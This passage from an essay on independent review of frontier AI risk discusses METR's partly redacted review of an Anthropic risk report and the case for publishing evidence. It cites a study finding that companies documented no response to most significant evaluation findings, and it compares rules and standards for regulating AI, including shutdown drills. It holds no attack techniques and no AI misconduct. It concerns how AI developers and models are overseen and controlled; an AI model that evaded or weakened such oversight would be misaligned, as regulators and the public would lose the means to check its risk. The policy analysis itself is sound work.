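Outside readers cannot weigh different interpretations of the redacted evidence, although METR says that much of it had several plausible ones. They can do so for one result that was not redacted. METR's main estimate of the speed-up, 1.9, fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can use the public scores to argue for either explanation.

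Such redactions do more damage when a verdict rests on judgement than when it rests on calculation. If a reviewer multiplies seven probabilities, or applies the rule of three to 300 clean trials, a reader can redo the calculation and see which assumptions it needs, even if the company hides the transcripts and publishes only the counts. But when a reviewer has weighed fifteen interviews against a set of ambiguous graphs, a reader can check the judgement only by weighing the same material herself. If that material is redacted, she has to take the reviewer's word for the verdict.

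How much a favourable review should raise a reader's confidence depends on how often the reviewer would also give one when the risk is not low. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a model's risk is low, and thinks a reviewer would agree 95% of the time if she is right. If the reviewer would also agree 50% of the time when she is wrong, a favourable review raises her confidence only to 88%. If that figure is 10%, her confidence rises to 97%. Nobody has the data to choose between 50% and 10% for METR or any other AI reviewer, because no reviewer has a record of verdicts on systems whose true risk later became clear.

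Insiders' impressions are a poor substitute for such a record. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have changed enormously since then, but programmers may still badly misjudge their own work while they are doing it.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence lets outside scientists tell competent evaluators from weak or overly friendly ones, and lets other companies learn which safety measures work. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this ideal in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in,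 although it didn't publish its prompts or code.

She also doubts that "verifying" safety cases is the right job for now. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and she would prefer outsiders to investigate important questions they choose themselves. Leveson might approve, since an investigator who starts from a question doesn't rely on the developer's list of dangers. But a company still has to decide whether to release its next model, and somebody should check the argument behind that decision.

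Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. If a company has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them would help its competitors do the same, which could increase the risk. METR also has to guard what it learns. It disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A second team could study the same confidential evidence and record its verdict before reading METR's. Readers would then at least learn whether two groups of experts agree.

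### Do companies act on what reviewers find?

Finding a flaw achieves little if the company ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence of what happened after evaluators reported their findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They judged that 211 of these were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

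For 154 of the 179, or 86%, Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case.

Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the significant risks, because a response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem without saying so would count as not having responded, and companies might stay silent because a public statement could help attackers or plaintiffs. A count of published findings could also easily miss problems fixed before publication. Anthropic, for example, had dealt with many of the issues in the draft of METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report before METR published it. The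 classification also depends on what Casper and colleagues considered significant and proportionate.

The figure is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on outside review. Even if companies fixed most of the problems, neither the public nor the next reviewer can see that they did. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements like the ones in those sectors, where companies must give access, respond to findings and fix problems, and somebody checks that they did. The 40% of Nimrod hazards that BAE left open would have been harder to overlook if someone had been obliged to ask about each one.

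### Who decides what is safe enough?

In the older industries, a company argues that it has met a regulator's goal, whereas an AI company mostly sets its own goals. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets public bodies check whether a company's claims are true but still leaves the company a great deal of say over which claims to make. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and twelve co-authors explain that the law is meant to produce evidence for later laws, because legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

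The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *Guardrails for growth*, a Commons committee report, identifies the same need for independent checks in Britain.

Governments will have trouble finding verifiers with no connection to the companies, because few people understand these systems well and the companies want to hire them. The Carnegie report, for example, openly lists its contributors' affiliations. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another works at Transluce, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, though one writer went to the California agency that handles emergencies. None of this discredits the report.

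### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement

A law could set a number that every system must meet, or require officials to judge each case by a general standard such as "acceptable risk". The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule takes more work to write than a standard, but it is easier to apply, and people can know in advance what they may do. With a standard, somebody has to work out what it requires every time it comes up, so rules are more worthwhile when the same situation recurs often.

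On this reasoning, frontier AI seems suited to case-by-case judgement. There are only a few developers, their models differ, and a detailed rule may be out of date before anyone has applied it many times. A numerical limit also requires an agreed method of measurement. The American limit on core damage in reactors works because regulators and engineers accept roughly the same method of calculation. Anthropic's own threshold, a doubling in the pace of its progress, had no such method, so METR and the company could look at nearly the same figures and describe them differently. If the threshold had been law, they would have argued in court about baselines.

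A general standard is only as good as the people who apply it. A company that applies it to itself will be tempted to find its own risk acceptable, and a regulator may become too lenient after years of working with the same few firms. The public can also tell more easily when a numerical limit has been broken than when a judgement was too lenient.

British safety regulators combine numerical limits with judgement. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally intolerable. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the principle that Feakins and colleagues recommend applies, and somebody has to judge when further reductions would cost too much. The figures are guidelines, but they stop a company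 from arguing that a risk of 1 in 100 is reasonable because its product is useful.

Nobody can yet calculate the risk of death from a frontier model well enough to apply limits like these to it. Legislators could still set numerical limits on things that can be measured, such as how quickly a developer must report a serious incident, how long a shutdown may take in an unannounced drill, and how many days the developer has to answer a reviewer's finding. They could also require companies to show a regulator everything they redact from a published review. Someone would still have to judge whether the whole system is safe enough, but the company would not do so alone.
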